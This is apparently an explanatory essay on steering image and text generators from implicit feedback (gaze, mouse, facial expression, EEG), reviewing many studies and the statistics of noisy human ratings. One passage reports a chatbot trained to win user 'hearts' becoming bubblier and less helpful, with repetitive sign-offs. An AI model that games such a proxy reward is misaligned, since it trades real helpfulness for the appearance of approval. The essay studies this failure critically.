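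In all of these experiments, programs rather than people scored the answers, by checking the arithmetic, comparing answers with known solutions or measuring their length. In a second task, which rewarded short answers, Qiu and colleagues ran 1,000 updates with 30 variants each, for a total of 30,000 variants, and scored each one on a set of prompts. Abdi and colleagues needed about 6,000 variants to get close to the maximum on Countdown. Ba and colleagues used 32 variants and went twice through GSM8K, a collection of about 7,500 school mathematics problems. If every variant answered every problem, they scored nearly half a million answers. A person who judged one answer from each of Qiu and colleagues' 30,000 variants, at five seconds per answer, would need almost 42 hours.

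ComPO, a method that Peter Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses only preferences that people have already given. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred. The method perturbs a language model's weights and checks whether this makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. ComPO estimates the direction of the update from these yes-or-no comparisons between two models. A computer can make any number of comparisons from one stored judgement, but nobody looks at what the changed model writes.

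## Reading preferences from gaze, mouse movement and facial expression

All the searches described so far can show Alice far more images than she can rate. Her unprompted reactions, such as a long look or a frown, could supply much more feedback, because she reacts to every image, even when she isn't asked to rate it.

Explicit feedback is scarce. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to any message, but only about 0.1% of messages get one, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *DRIFT* that the people who do rate answers often hold extreme opinions, positive or negative. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that asking users for ratings frequently makes them less satisfied.

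### Why a decoder needs explicit labels

To build a decoder, researchers record people's reactions, ask the same people for ratings or choices, and fit a model that predicts the answers from the reactions. The decoder therefore depends on explicit feedback collected beforehand, and it estimates whatever kind of preference those people were asked about. If they chose the more attractive of two images, it estimates attractiveness rather than resemblance to Alice's street.

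Some methods depend on explicit ratings only indirectly. Wang and colleagues trained language models on conversations in which users had shown dissatisfaction, for example by correcting the model. In a set of about 89,000 conversations, 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. GPT-4 assigned these labels using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the definition of dissatisfaction still came from the few people who give such ratings.

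Han and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when a system optimises such a label. They trained a model to predict which messages would receive a heart, then trained the chatbot partly to score well with that model. In a live test, the version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts. But users often give hearts when ending a conversation on a warm note. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, its helpfulness score fell, and too much optimisation produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A heart is explicit feedback in the sense used here, because the user taps it deliberately, but a decoder trained on hearts would have the same problem.

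### Mouse and gaze while reading answers

Chang and colleagues built a dataset called IFLLM to find out whether ordinary webcams and mice are good enough to decode preferences. Crowd workers picked topics from a list of Wikipedia subjects and asked language models at least three questions about each. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse and estimated from the webcam where the worker was looking. The dataset contains 1,336 questions and their answers, from 59 workers. For 695 of the questions, the worker saw answers from two models side by side and said which was better.

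The study began with 83 workers, 27 of whom together completed 80% of the tasks. The researchers later removed 24 workers whose data or written summaries were poor.

The decoder was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs included how long the worker spent on each answer and how far into it they read. The table gives the proportion of side-by-side choices that each version predicted correctly.

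| What the decoder used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The text of the question and answers | 55% |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% |
| Both | 64% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the text alone was almost useless. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger model, reached only 53% from the text. All the answers came from capable models and rarely contained obvious errors, so little in the text distinguished them. The workers' behaviour therefore added information missing from the text.

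The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful inputs using all the data, including the choices on which they later tested the decoder. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. With 695 choices, each percentage has a standard error of nearly two points, so the difference between 63% and 64% means little.

The most useful signal depended on the length of the answer. People can read a short answer without touching the mouse, so the mouse's position was only weakly related to where they were looking, and the forest relied much more on gaze for these answers. Long answers didn't fit in the text box, so workers had to scroll, and the mouse showed how far they had read. Alice's four images fit on one screen, so her mouse would probably reveal little before she clicks.

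Chang and colleagues then used the decoders' predictions to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and those from the mouse-only decoder raised it by 0.35, with standard errors of about 0.05. The decoder that used both gaze and mouse movement was the most accurate, but its predictions raised the score by only 0.19. Those from the gaze-only decoder raised it by 0.11.

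Training directly on the workers' own choices also raised the score by only 0.11. This is odd, because the decoder imitated those choices imperfectly. Chang and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which gave more weight to the decoder's confident predictions. The workers' choices had no measure of confidence, so they needed a different method. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence of preference than a direct answer. It also relies mainly on a language model's judgements, although human raters favoured the model trained on both signals in a small check with 30 questions.

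### Gaze on images and on text

Generated images are closer to Alice's case. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, showed 30 people 60 pairs of images each, with the prompt above each pair, and recorded their gaze with a laboratory eye tracker. Participants pressed a key to choose an image from each pair, taking 11 seconds on average.

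Participants looked at both images about equally until about one second before the key press, when their gaze began to shift towards the image they would choose. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at it about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this the gaze cascade. The last place a participant looked alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. A decoder that left out the last look and used viewing times, numbers of looks and similar measures was right 68% of the time for people it had not been trained on.

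The final second before the answer could explain the entire difference in viewing time between the two images. If the chosen image's share of viewing rises steadily from 50% to 80% during that second, it gains up to 0.3 seconds over the other image, compared with an average gain of 0.17 seconds over the whole trial. Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret the 68% as a sign that people look more at the chosen image throughout the decision, but the viewing times include the final second. They call learning from gaze alone premature, since the clearest signal arrives just before the person answers anyway.

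With text, the relationship can reverse. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people reading pairs of answers from language models, one answer after the other. The readers spent more time per word on the rejected answers, but the difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. In IFLLM, by contrast, workers tended to spend longer on the answers they preferred.

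Both can be true, because the preferred answers in the 2025 study were also longer. Suppose someone reads a good 100-word answer at 0.25 seconds per word and a poor 60-word answer at 0.3 seconds per word. They spend 25 seconds on the good answer and 18 on the poor one, even though they spend longer on each word of the poor one. A designer who assumed that people look longer at what they like could therefore infer the opposite of the reader's preference. The 2025 study also took its preference labels from the dataset that supplied the answers, so the labels may not match what the 24 readers preferred.

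Much of the research on gaze and language models doesn't record anyone's eyes. It uses a model that predicts how long a typical reader would look at each word. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added such predictions to reward models. Accuracy rose from about 66% to 70–71% on one set of human preferences, and from 53–55% to as much as 62% on another. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used simulated reading times to divide the reward for an answer among its words:

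rᵢ = R·exp(tᵢ) / Σ exp(tⱼ),

where R is the reward for the whole answer and tᵢ is the predicted reading time of word i. With the PPO algorithm, training levelled off 1.5 to 2 times sooner, at a similar final quality.

These gains may be useful to developers, but they can't help a system learn what Alice likes, because simulated gaze is calculated from the text and is the same for every reader. It probably works by indicating which words matter. The 2025 reading study compared recorded and simulated gaze. For answers on which all three readers agreed, recorded reading times differed between preferred and rejected answers, but simulated reading times did not differ significantly.

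### Learning from faces

Facial expressions improved a generative model as early as 2018. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, worked with Sketch RNN, which draws simple sketches of things such as cats and crabs from a code of 128 numbers. They proceeded in four steps:

1. In a pilot, seven people rated the quality of 30 sketches while a camera recorded their faces. Contentment and amusement went with high ratings (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55), and concentration and sadness with low ones (−0.58 and −0.41).
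2. A website then recorded the expressions of 28 people as they looked at 334 sketches.
3. The researchers trained one network to predict the expression from the code, and another to change random codes so that the predicted expression improved.
4. Viewers compared sketches from the adapted model with sketches from the original, without knowing which was which.

The adapted model's sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness among 76 viewers. In a separate test, 79 viewers preferred the adapted model's sketches to the original model's in 62% of the comparisons where they expressed a preference (2,843 to 1,770). The adaptation used only 63 to 69 sketches of each kind of object.

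That number is close to Alice's budget, but the reactions came from many people, and the adapted model learned their average preferences. Jaques and colleagues also collected all the reactions before they adapted the model. Their procedure is therefore closer to RLHF, with facial expressions in place of labels, than to a search that reads Alice's face before choosing the next image.

*FERGI* (Feng, Ma and de Sa, 2023) tested how well facial movements predict people's preferences among images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Thirty-three people wrote their own prompts, looked at each resulting image for five seconds in front of a webcam, and later ranked the images for each prompt. When a decoder using only facial movements predicted which of two images a person had ranked higher, it was right 59% of the time for people it had not been trained on. Existing models that score an image against its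 prompt reached 65.8% when combined, and adding facial movements raised this to 68.6%. The gain is small, but it comes from information about the individual viewer, which the scoring models lack.

### Calibrating for one person

An eye tracker must be calibrated to match the position of a person's eyes to points on the screen. After calibration, the laboratory tracker in the image study had an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. This is accurate enough to identify which image someone is looking at, but an error of that size can place a reader's gaze on the wrong line of text. In the OASST-ETC study, readers therefore looked at a cross before each answer so the researchers could correct any shift in the measured gaze position. IFLLM's webcam tracker was less accurate, so its website used large text. The tracker also needed calibration in every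 session.

Measurements of facial expression need a different correction because some people look cheerful or stern at rest. Jaques and colleagues compared each expression with the person's average, while Feng and colleagues measured how much each facial movement increased after the image appeared.

Neither correction shows how closely Alice's expressions follow her preferences. To measure that, she has to make explicit choices that can be compared with the decoder's predictions. If the decoder's true accuracy for her is 64%, the standard error of the estimate is 15 percentage points after ten choices and 7 after 50, so she could use her entire budget and still not know whether the decoder is right 57% or 71% of the time.

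### Reactions to length, position and novelty

A decoder's predictions can also depend on something other than an answer's content, such as its length. One of IFLLM's inputs was the furthest character the worker looked at, and higher values made the decoder more likely to predict that the worker preferred the answer. Longer answers allow higher values, so this input partly measures length. Testing the decoder on pairs of answers of equal length would show how much it learns from the reading itself.

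Position also affects reading time. IFLLM's workers read the left answer faster than the right one. Suppose Alice looks at the left image half a second longer regardless of what it shows. If the system always puts its current best image on the left, the decoder will keep classifying that image as the one she prefers, and the search will stop making progress. Papadopoulos and colleagues placed their images left or right at random, so such a habit adds noise instead of a consistent bias. A system could also estimate Alice's average preference for one side and subtract it.

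The effect of novelty is harder to remove. Jaques and colleagues noticed people smiling at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own face on the webcam, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. In Feng and colleagues' data, smiling correlated more strongly with how extreme a rating was (0.14) than with how high it was (0.08). Lowering the brows, as in a frown, had a stronger correlation with how high the rating was (−0.18). A picture of Alice's street with a car parked on a roof might make her smile more than an accurate one, and a search that treated smiles as approval would then favour pictures with similar errors.

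People in Jaques and colleagues' sessions also looked sadder, on average, the more sketches they had seen (a correlation of 0.25). A decoder that doesn't account for this could misclassify a bored viewer as one who dislikes the later images.

### How many readings replace an answer

A decoder can be treated as a noisy channel. Alice's preference between two images goes in, and a reading comes out that is correct with probability p. If the errors are independent, the system can take n readings of the same pair and use the majority. The number of correct readings then has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the mean must be about 1.645 standard deviations above n/2, which gives

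n ≈ 2.7·p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

The table applies this to three accuracies, using exact probabilities for the last two. Its final column gives the most information 50 readings can provide, 50 × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) is the entropy of a single reading's error.

| Accuracy of one reading | Readings per reliable comparison | Comparisons settled by 50 readings | Information from 50 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
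| 55% | about 270 | 0 | 0.4 bits |
| 64% | 33 | 1 | 2.9 bits |
| 81% | 5 | 10 | 15 bits |

None of the decoders above reaches 81%. At IFLLM's 64%, reactions to 50 pairs would settle only one comparison reliably. A search can move on before settling each comparison, since a surrogate can combine weak evidence from many pairs. But collecting the 27 bits that Alice's eight sliders require would still take at least 470 readings at 64%, or almost an hour and a half at the image study's 11 seconds per pair.

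These figures are optimistic, because researchers measure a decoder's accuracy against people's answers, which contain errors of their own. If Alice's answer is right with probability a, and the decoder matches her answer with probability d, then a reading is right with probability

a·d + (1 − a)(1 − d),

provided the two kinds of error are independent. For two images one point apart, a was 76% in the running example. With d = 64%, a reading is right only 57% of the time, and a reliable comparison takes about 125 readings instead of 33. One click from Alice on that pair then provides about 13 times as much information as one reading of her reaction. Repeated readings are also unlikely to have independent errors, as the majority vote requires.

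Reactions may therefore be more useful alongside Alice's clicks than in place of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each choice. They switched between the images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. A decoder using the number of switches distinguished confident choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common kind.

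The researchers suggest giving hesitant choices less weight when training reward models, though they have not tested this. A search could do the same for Alice by using a larger σ whenever she looks back and forth a lot before clicking. If the decoder's estimate of her confidence were wrong, the search would give that click too much or too little weight, but the click would still show which image she had picked.

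## Steering live from brain signals

Unlike gaze, mouse movement and facial expression, brain signals do not require the person to move, so they could also serve people who cannot press a button or speak.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons, along with much larger signals from blinks and muscles. An evoked response is the part of the recording that follows an event, such as the appearance of a picture, at a consistent delay. In a single trial, unrelated activity mostly hides it, so researchers average many trials. The best-known example is the P300, a positive voltage towards the back of the head that starts roughly 300 milliseconds after someone notices something rare and relevant to their task. In the first experiment below, relevant pictures raised this voltage by an average of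 2.4 microvolts. If the background activity varied by 10 microvolts from trial to trial, researchers would need to average the responses to about 70 pictures to reduce the random error to half the size of the effect. A decoder can judge a single trial better than this suggests by combining measurements from many electrodes and moments.

### Averaging the faces that someone was looking for

In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020) recorded brain signals from 30 people as they watched computer-generated faces, shown two per second. The generator produced each face from a code of 512 numbers. The researchers named a category for each of eight tasks: female, male, young, old, blond, dark-haired, smiling or not smiling. Participants concentrated on the faces that fitted the category. Each task had four sequences, each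 containing 20 faces from the named category and 50 from the opposite one.

A decoder then predicted from each response whether the face was relevant. For the blond task, it learned from the same person's responses in the other tasks, except the dark-haired one. It therefore had to detect the person's reaction to a face they were looking for, rather than their reaction to blond hair. Given one relevant and one irrelevant face, the decoders ranked the relevant one higher 79% of the time on average.

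The final code was the average of the codes that the decoder selected:

ẑ = Σ yᵢ·zᵢ / Σ yᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the code of face i, and yᵢ is 1 if the decoder was more than 70% confident that the face was relevant and 0 otherwise. The average was taken over 5 to 60 codes, depending on the person and task.

Averaging works because the selected faces share the wanted feature and differ in most other ways. With 30 codes, random differences shrink by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, while the shared feature remains. Some wrongly selected faces do little harm. Suppose blond faces lie at +1 and dark-haired ones at −1 along some direction in the code. If 80% of the selected faces are blond, the average is still +0.6.

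One to three months later, the participants returned and picked out the generated faces that matched each category. Neither they nor the assistant knew how the system had made each face. Participants chose 90% of the faces made from codes that the decoder had labelled relevant and 2.5% of those made from codes it had labelled irrelevant. They chose 42.3% of the control faces, which were made from codes selected at random by shuffling the decoder's labels.

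The random faces were at a slight disadvantage because 50 of every 70 faces came from the opposite category. In the example above, a random selection has an average of −0.43, which is biased toward the opposite category. But this bias can't explain the difference between 42% and 90%, and the control shows that the EEG made a large contribution.

However, the loop did not run live. Image generation was too slow at the time, so the researchers chose the pictures in advance and generated the final faces from the recordings afterwards. Participants never saw an image that depended on their earlier responses. Spapé agreed with reviewers that participants had exercised control rather blindly, in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's interview *Computers Generate Faces Based on Mental Maps* (2020).

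The main advantage of this procedure is its speed. Assuming normally distributed outputs, a decoder with this ranking accuracy could correctly classify about 71% of relevant faces and the same share of irrelevant ones. With 20 relevant faces in every 70, each response conveys about 0.11 bits, which gives nearly 14 bits per minute at two faces per second. Comparing random pairs, at the earlier figures of 0.5 bits and 11 seconds per comparison, yields less than 3 bits per minute. The calculation leaves out calibration and assumes independent errors. It also applies to a clear category, whereas most pictures of Alice's street would be neither plainly right nor plainly wrong.

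In *Brain Supervised Image Editing*, Davis and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of signal to learn how to edit images. They asked 30 people to look for features such as "old" or "smiling", and used the labels decoded from their EEG to find the direction in the generator's code that changes each feature. Editing new images with these directions worked about as well as with directions learned from manual labels. Brain signals could therefore help to build Alice's sliders, even if she then moved them by hand.

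### Faces that a particular person finds attractive

People largely agree about who is blond, but less about who is attractive. Spapé, Davis and colleagues therefore chose attractiveness as a task without a common right answer in *Brain-Computer Interface for Generating Personally Attractive Images* (2023, first published online in 2021). Thirty participants viewed hundreds of generated faces and paid attention to those they found attractive. The system identified these faces from the EEG and used the faces' codes to generate new portraits for each participant.

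The University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder* reports that the portraits agreed with participants' preferences more than 80% of the time in a double-blind test against matched controls. As in the category study, participants judged the results in a later session, so this was not a live loop either.

There is independent evidence that EEG contains information about personal taste. Kaiser and Nyga (2020), in *Tracking cortical representations of facial attractiveness using time-resolved representational similarity analysis*, had people view and rate 100 photographs of faces. From 150 to 200 milliseconds after a face appeared, EEG response patterns were related to each viewer's own ratings, and the sex or age of the face did not explain the relationship.

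It is harder to tell how personal the generated portraits were. Averaged faces tend to look attractive to most people, and Spapé said in the interview that the men's portraits were remarkably similar, while the women's varied more. Shared taste could therefore explain part of the success. A strong test would be to show participants portraits made from their own responses and from other people's, and see whether they prefer their own.

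*Reading Attraction in the Brain* (2021), a blog post about the study, raises a different objection, that the procedure would also have worked if participants had swiped left or right. The experiment did not compare EEG with such choices, so it does not show whether the brain signal reveals anything that a deliberate answer would not. Participants were also told to attend to attractive faces, so their responses were less spontaneous than a smile or a long look.

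### Recovering a face without calibration

These decoders need labelled examples from the person who will use them. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) presents CURSOR, a method for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) that needs no labels.

Suppose the system guesses that the person has a particular face h in mind. It calculates the distance from the code of h to the code of each face shown, then fits a linear regression that predicts these distances from the EEG. If the guess is right, the EEG should help to predict the distances, because they measure how close each face was to the person's target. Otherwise, the distances should have little to do with the responses.

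Some wrong guesses are easy to predict for a trivial reason. A face far from everything shown is at nearly the same distance from every picture, so a regression can do well without using the EEG. To correct for this, the method fits a second regression after randomly reassigning the EEG responses to different faces. The score is

S(h) = prediction error with shuffled responses / prediction error with the real responses.

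The best guess is the h with the highest score. Grizou and colleagues searched for it with CMA-ES, after reducing the 512-number code to 10 dimensions. Unlike the evolution strategies described earlier, this search can test a thousand guesses on the same recordings without showing the person another picture.

The dataset contained 9,234 responses from 29 people, who had silently counted appearances of a face the researchers specified. After the search, the best guess was on average 0.93 from the target, while two controls that could not use the EEG ended more than 22 away. In a separate test, 53 people could not distinguish faces separated by a distance of 1.6, but almost always could at 16.3.

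These results depend on an artificial step. The original recordings involved 17 targets, but the researchers wanted complete datasets with a single target each. They kept the EEG responses and calculated new codes at the same distances from the chosen target. The algorithm therefore worked with faces that the participants had never seen.

This step assumes that the EEG depends only on a face's distance from the target. In a real session, a face with the wrong hair and one with the wrong age might evoke different responses even if they are equally far from the target. The shuffled control can't reveal this problem, since it uses the same substituted faces. The method needs a test on the original pictures to show how well it recovers a target.

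The search also needs a lot of data. It still came within 5 of the target with about 2,000 randomly chosen responses, which take about 17 minutes to collect at two pictures per second. Responses to pictures near the target mattered most. When the researchers removed those within 15 of the target, the search no longer came within 5, even though more than 4,000 responses remained. Grizou and colleagues did not run a live version, which might need fewer responses if it showed more faces near its current best guess.

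### How MindPilot chooses the next image

MindPilot, the system by Li and colleagues that treats the brain as a non-differentiable function, does choose new images while the person is watching. Its reward for an image is the similarity between two sets of EEG features, one from the response to that image and one from a target response. The search combines a pool of existing pictures with a generator:

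1. The system samples some pictures and calculates their rewards. At the start, every picture in the pool is equally likely.
2. It moves the scores of the best pictures a tenth of the way towards their rewards.
3. It spreads part of these scores to the rest of the pool, giving more to pictures with similar CLIP features.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities for the next round.
5. A Gaussian process, the usual surrogate in Bayesian optimisation, predicts the reward from an image's CLIP features. The slope of this prediction gives the direction in which to change the features.
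6. A diffusion model, SDXL-Lightning, draws new images from the changed features. The system also mixes the features of successful images, keeps the originals and adds unused pictures from the pool.

The gradient of the brain's response is unavailable, so the fifth step uses the surrogate's gradient instead. Unlike standard Bayesian optimisation, this step looks only for a local improvement, which is easier in a space of 1,024 features than searching for the best point overall.

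The published score formulas would hardly concentrate the search, though. In a pool of 600 pictures, each score starts at 1/600. A reward of 0.8 raises a picture's score to about 0.07, and since its probability is proportional to exp(score), it becomes only about 7% more likely than a picture that earned nothing. Even a picture that earned the highest possible reward in every round would never become twice as likely. Li and colleagues mention that their code adds a penalty term, so it may behave differently from the formulas.

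### MindPilot with a simulated brain

Most of the evidence for MindPilot comes from simulations that used a neural network to predict the EEG response to each image instead of recording it from a person. The best network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with real responses from ten people. This is fairly close to the lower noise ceiling of 0.39, a conservative estimate of what a perfect predictor could achieve given the noise in the recordings.

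In these simulations, ten rounds of guidance by EEG features produced images with a CLIP similarity to the target of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for random guidance and 0.78 for guidance by the target image's own features. This comparison shows that the search can exploit information in the predicted responses.

However, a simulated brain is an easier evaluator than Alice. The network gives the same response every time it receives the same picture, and blinking and boredom don't affect its signals. Li and colleagues also found that a decoder could identify images much more accurately from simulated signals than from real ones. In another simulation, similarity to the target response rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.74 in the first round and 0.85 in the best round, though the last figure exaggerates the improvement because the best round was picked afterwards.

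With few queries, the choice of optimiser made little difference. After ten samples, MindPilot's two versions had EEG scores of 0.521 and 0.526, compared with 0.525 for standard Bayesian optimisation and 0.521 for CMA-ES. After 50 samples, MindPilot reached 0.529 and 0.533, while the other two stayed at about 0.52. However, D3PO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 0.550. MindPilot's advantage was clearer after 200 samples, when its versions scored 0.534 and 0.538 while D3PO fell to 0.519.

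### MindPilot with people

Ten people took part in the live EEG task. A computer picked a target image at random, and the participant studied it for a minute. The system then showed a series of images for five seconds each and used the EEG response to choose later ones. Participants also rated each image's similarity to the remembered target from 0 to 1. The search did not use these ratings, so they provide a separate check on its progress.

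The ratings rose over the ten rounds, and the scores calculated from EEG correlated with them. The correlation analyses include only six of the ten participants, because Li and colleagues excluded four for poor data quality. They acknowledge that the study materials contain no numerical threshold for exclusion. If the researchers could see how well each person's scores matched the ratings before deciding whom to exclude, the exclusions might have inflated the correlation. The average rise in ratings includes all ten people, so it does not have this problem.

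The live task had no reported sham condition, in which the system would have used random signals or another person's EEG, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the participant's brain. Some of it may have come from people expecting later images to be better, or from their memory of the target shifting towards what they had just seen. To save time, the system skipped the usual removal of eye and muscle signals, so some of the useful information may have come from the eyes. That would matter to someone who can't control their eye movements, though not much to Alice.

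A bigger obstacle for Alice is that the search needs a specified EEG representation of the target to aim at. The experimenters could supply one because they had chosen the target from a known set of images. Nobody has a recording of Alice's response to a street that no longer looks the way she remembers it. CURSOR would suit her better in this respect because it treats the target as unknown.

A separate experiment used MindPilot to improve people's mood. The same number of participants rated each image from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant), and their average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The search used these ratings instead of EEG, so the result supports the optimiser but isn't evidence for steering by brain signals. This experiment had no random arm either, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the optimiser rather than from seeing more pictures.

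### A signal that only says "try again"

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a decoder that uses brain signals to estimate only whether the user is satisfied with an image. They designed the system for people with conditions such as ALS, a disease that gradually takes away movement and speech.

To train the decoder, the researchers recorded EEG from ten healthy people over 130 trials each. In each trial, the participant read a prompt, saw an image generated from it and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The participant then judged the image again, and the researchers discarded the trial if the two answers differed. The best decoder, pretrained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, was right 80.7% of the time on balanced data, where guessing would give 50%.

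It seems unlikely that the decoder was just detecting hand movement. It used the two seconds of signal ending 0.3 seconds before the button press, and accuracy was highest one to two seconds before the press. Removing the frontal electrodes lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing those over the areas that control movement had the smallest effect.

Live use would be harder for two reasons. Discarding inconsistent trials removes the borderline images, which Alice would be least sure about, and a live system can't identify them in advance. In the training data, the button press also marks which two seconds to analyse, and someone who can't press a button provides no such marker.

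Zhang and colleagues do not report testing the decoder on people outside its training data, and they write that performance without calibration for each person is "still limited". A new user would therefore probably have to label some images first. The recording session took about an hour and a half, so calibration on that scale would exceed Alice's whole budget before the search began.

An image generator produces a picture from the user's prompt, and the decoder reads the user's EEG while they look at it. If the decoder estimates at least a 50% probability that the user is satisfied, the system stops. Otherwise, a language model that can see images compares the picture with the prompt, criticises the picture and rewrites the prompt for another attempt. This can happen up to five times.

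Five people judged the results for seven image generators. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92% after the loop. With Wan2.2, it rose from 33% to 65%, and with Stable Diffusion XL from 3% to 28%.

Zhang and colleagues compared these results only with the first attempt. They did not report a version that always retried, or one that retried at random equally often. They interpret the steady rise in GPT-4o's scores over five rounds as evidence that the EEG guides the improvement, but a language model that keeps correcting a prompt could produce the same pattern without any EEG.

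The signal could improve the final image through selection alone, because the system would accept most good images and reject most bad ones. For a rough calculation, assume that new attempts are no better than the first and that the decoder is right 80.7% of the time for good and bad images alike. With up to five retries, the success rate would then rise from 65% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 33% to 65% for Wan2.2 and from 3% to 10% for Stable Diffusion XL.

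The brain signal could therefore account for most of the improvement with GPT-4o and all of it with Wan2.2. If the assumptions hold, better prompts must also have helped with Stable Diffusion XL. But the calculation probably overestimates the signal's contribution, because a generator that fails on a difficult prompt is likely to fail on it again. Only a comparison with automatic retries can separate the signal's effect from that of better prompts.

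This kind of signal would help Alice little even if the decoder worked perfectly. The language model has her prompt but no image of her street, so a bad reaction doesn't show whether the roof or the light should change. At 80.7% accuracy, each reaction conveys at most 0.29 bits, while choosing among four images can convey up to 2 bits. The loop is better suited to someone whose prompt describes what they want but whose generator keeps failing to produce it.

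### Instructed targets and unstated preferences

The studies differ most in where the target came from and whether they can rule out other explanations for their success.

| Study | Live loop | What the brain signal controlled | Random or sham arm | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangassalo and colleagues | No | Which codes to average | Yes, shuffled labels | Category named by the researchers |
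| Spapé and colleagues | No | Which faces shaped the portrait | Matched controls | The participant's own taste |
| Grizou and colleagues | No | The score of each guessed face | Yes, shuffled responses | Face shown by the researchers |
| Li and colleagues, EEG task | Yes | Which images came next | None reported | Image picked by a computer |
| Li and colleagues, mood task | Yes | Nothing; ratings guided the search | None reported | The participant's own feelings |
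| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Whether to try again | None reported | Written prompt |

The evidence is strongest when researchers tell people which kind of face to look for. EEG can then supply enough information to generate such a face, and Kangassalo and colleagues' control makes chance an implausible explanation. Only the attractiveness study used brain signals to approach a preference that nobody had stated, and it relied on recorded signals and faces chosen in advance.

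None of these experiments combined a live loop, an unstated preference and a sham signal. Alice's search would need the first two, and the sham signal would show whether her brain signals were steering it. Until someone runs an experiment with all three, EEG is most promising for people who cannot click. Alice can click, which requires no electrode cap or calibration session.

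## Where human noise breaks the guarantees

Clicking avoids a decoder's errors, but Alice can still make her own. The theorems behind the search methods allow only certain kinds of error. Jamieson and colleagues, for instance, assume that errors in scores average zero, have a fixed variance and are independent of one another. The GP-UCB theorem makes the same assumptions and adds that the errors are Gaussian. Both results also assume that the evaluator has a single utility and reports it honestly. People violate all five shared assumptions, and asking more questions fixes only some of the resulting problems.

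### Errors that lean one way

Suppose Alice's score is y = f(z) + b(z) + ε, where ε averages zero and b(z) is a bias that depends on the image and lies between −B and B. With enough answers the ε terms cancel. The search then finds ẑ, the setting that maximises f + b, while the best setting for Alice is z*. Since ẑ maximises f + b,

f(ẑ) + b(ẑ) ≥ f(z*) + b(z*), and therefore

f(z*) − f(ẑ) ≤ b(ẑ) − b(z*) ≤ 2B.

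The loss can reach 2B. Take B = 1, and suppose that after thousands of answers every image averages 7. One of them may be an 8 that Alice underrates, while all the others are 6s that she overrates. The scores contain no information about which image is the 8, so any method may return an image 2 points worse than the best.

Comparisons have the same weakness. If image A is worth 8 and image B 7.5, but a bias adds a point to B's appeal, Alice picks A only 36% of the time. Asking her 25 times and taking the majority answer lowers A's chance of winning to about 8%.

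A bias that is the same for every image does no harm because it doesn't change the ranking. In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, the experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, but this matters only if their ratings are pooled. It is more worrying that, in the study's comparisons, every expert chose the painting labelled A more often than the one labelled B, between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. If the labels were assigned randomly, the experts were biased towards one position.

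*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that when people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13 points lower than the more consistent half. The paper treats this as evidence against ordinary symmetric noise. Carelessness may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Random answers average about 50, so they would lower the mean if most of the prompts deserved higher ratings.

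The ends of Alice's scale have a similar effect. With σ = 1 and a maximum score of 10, an image worth 10 to her gets an average score of 9.6 and one worth 9 gets 8.9, so about a third of the difference disappears.

A biased search can look normal while it runs, because the scores stabilise, the surrogate becomes more certain, and Alice may be perfectly consistent. The bias becomes visible only when something that should be irrelevant changes, such as which image is on the left. Randomising the positions helps with that bias, but not with one tied to the picture itself, such as a preference for bright colours. To address that kind, the designer has to change the question, for example from "Which do you like better?" to "Which looks more like your street?"

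### When averaging stops helping

Suppose Alice scores the same image k times, and the errors in any two of her scores have correlation ρ. The average contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its variance is

(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

As k grows, the variance of the average approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With ρ = 0.2, ten scores are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, 50 are equivalent to 4.6, and no number of scores is equivalent to more than 5. If σ = 1, the error of the average never falls below 0.45 points, so averaging can't reach the error of 0.29 required to separate the two images in the evolution-strategy example.

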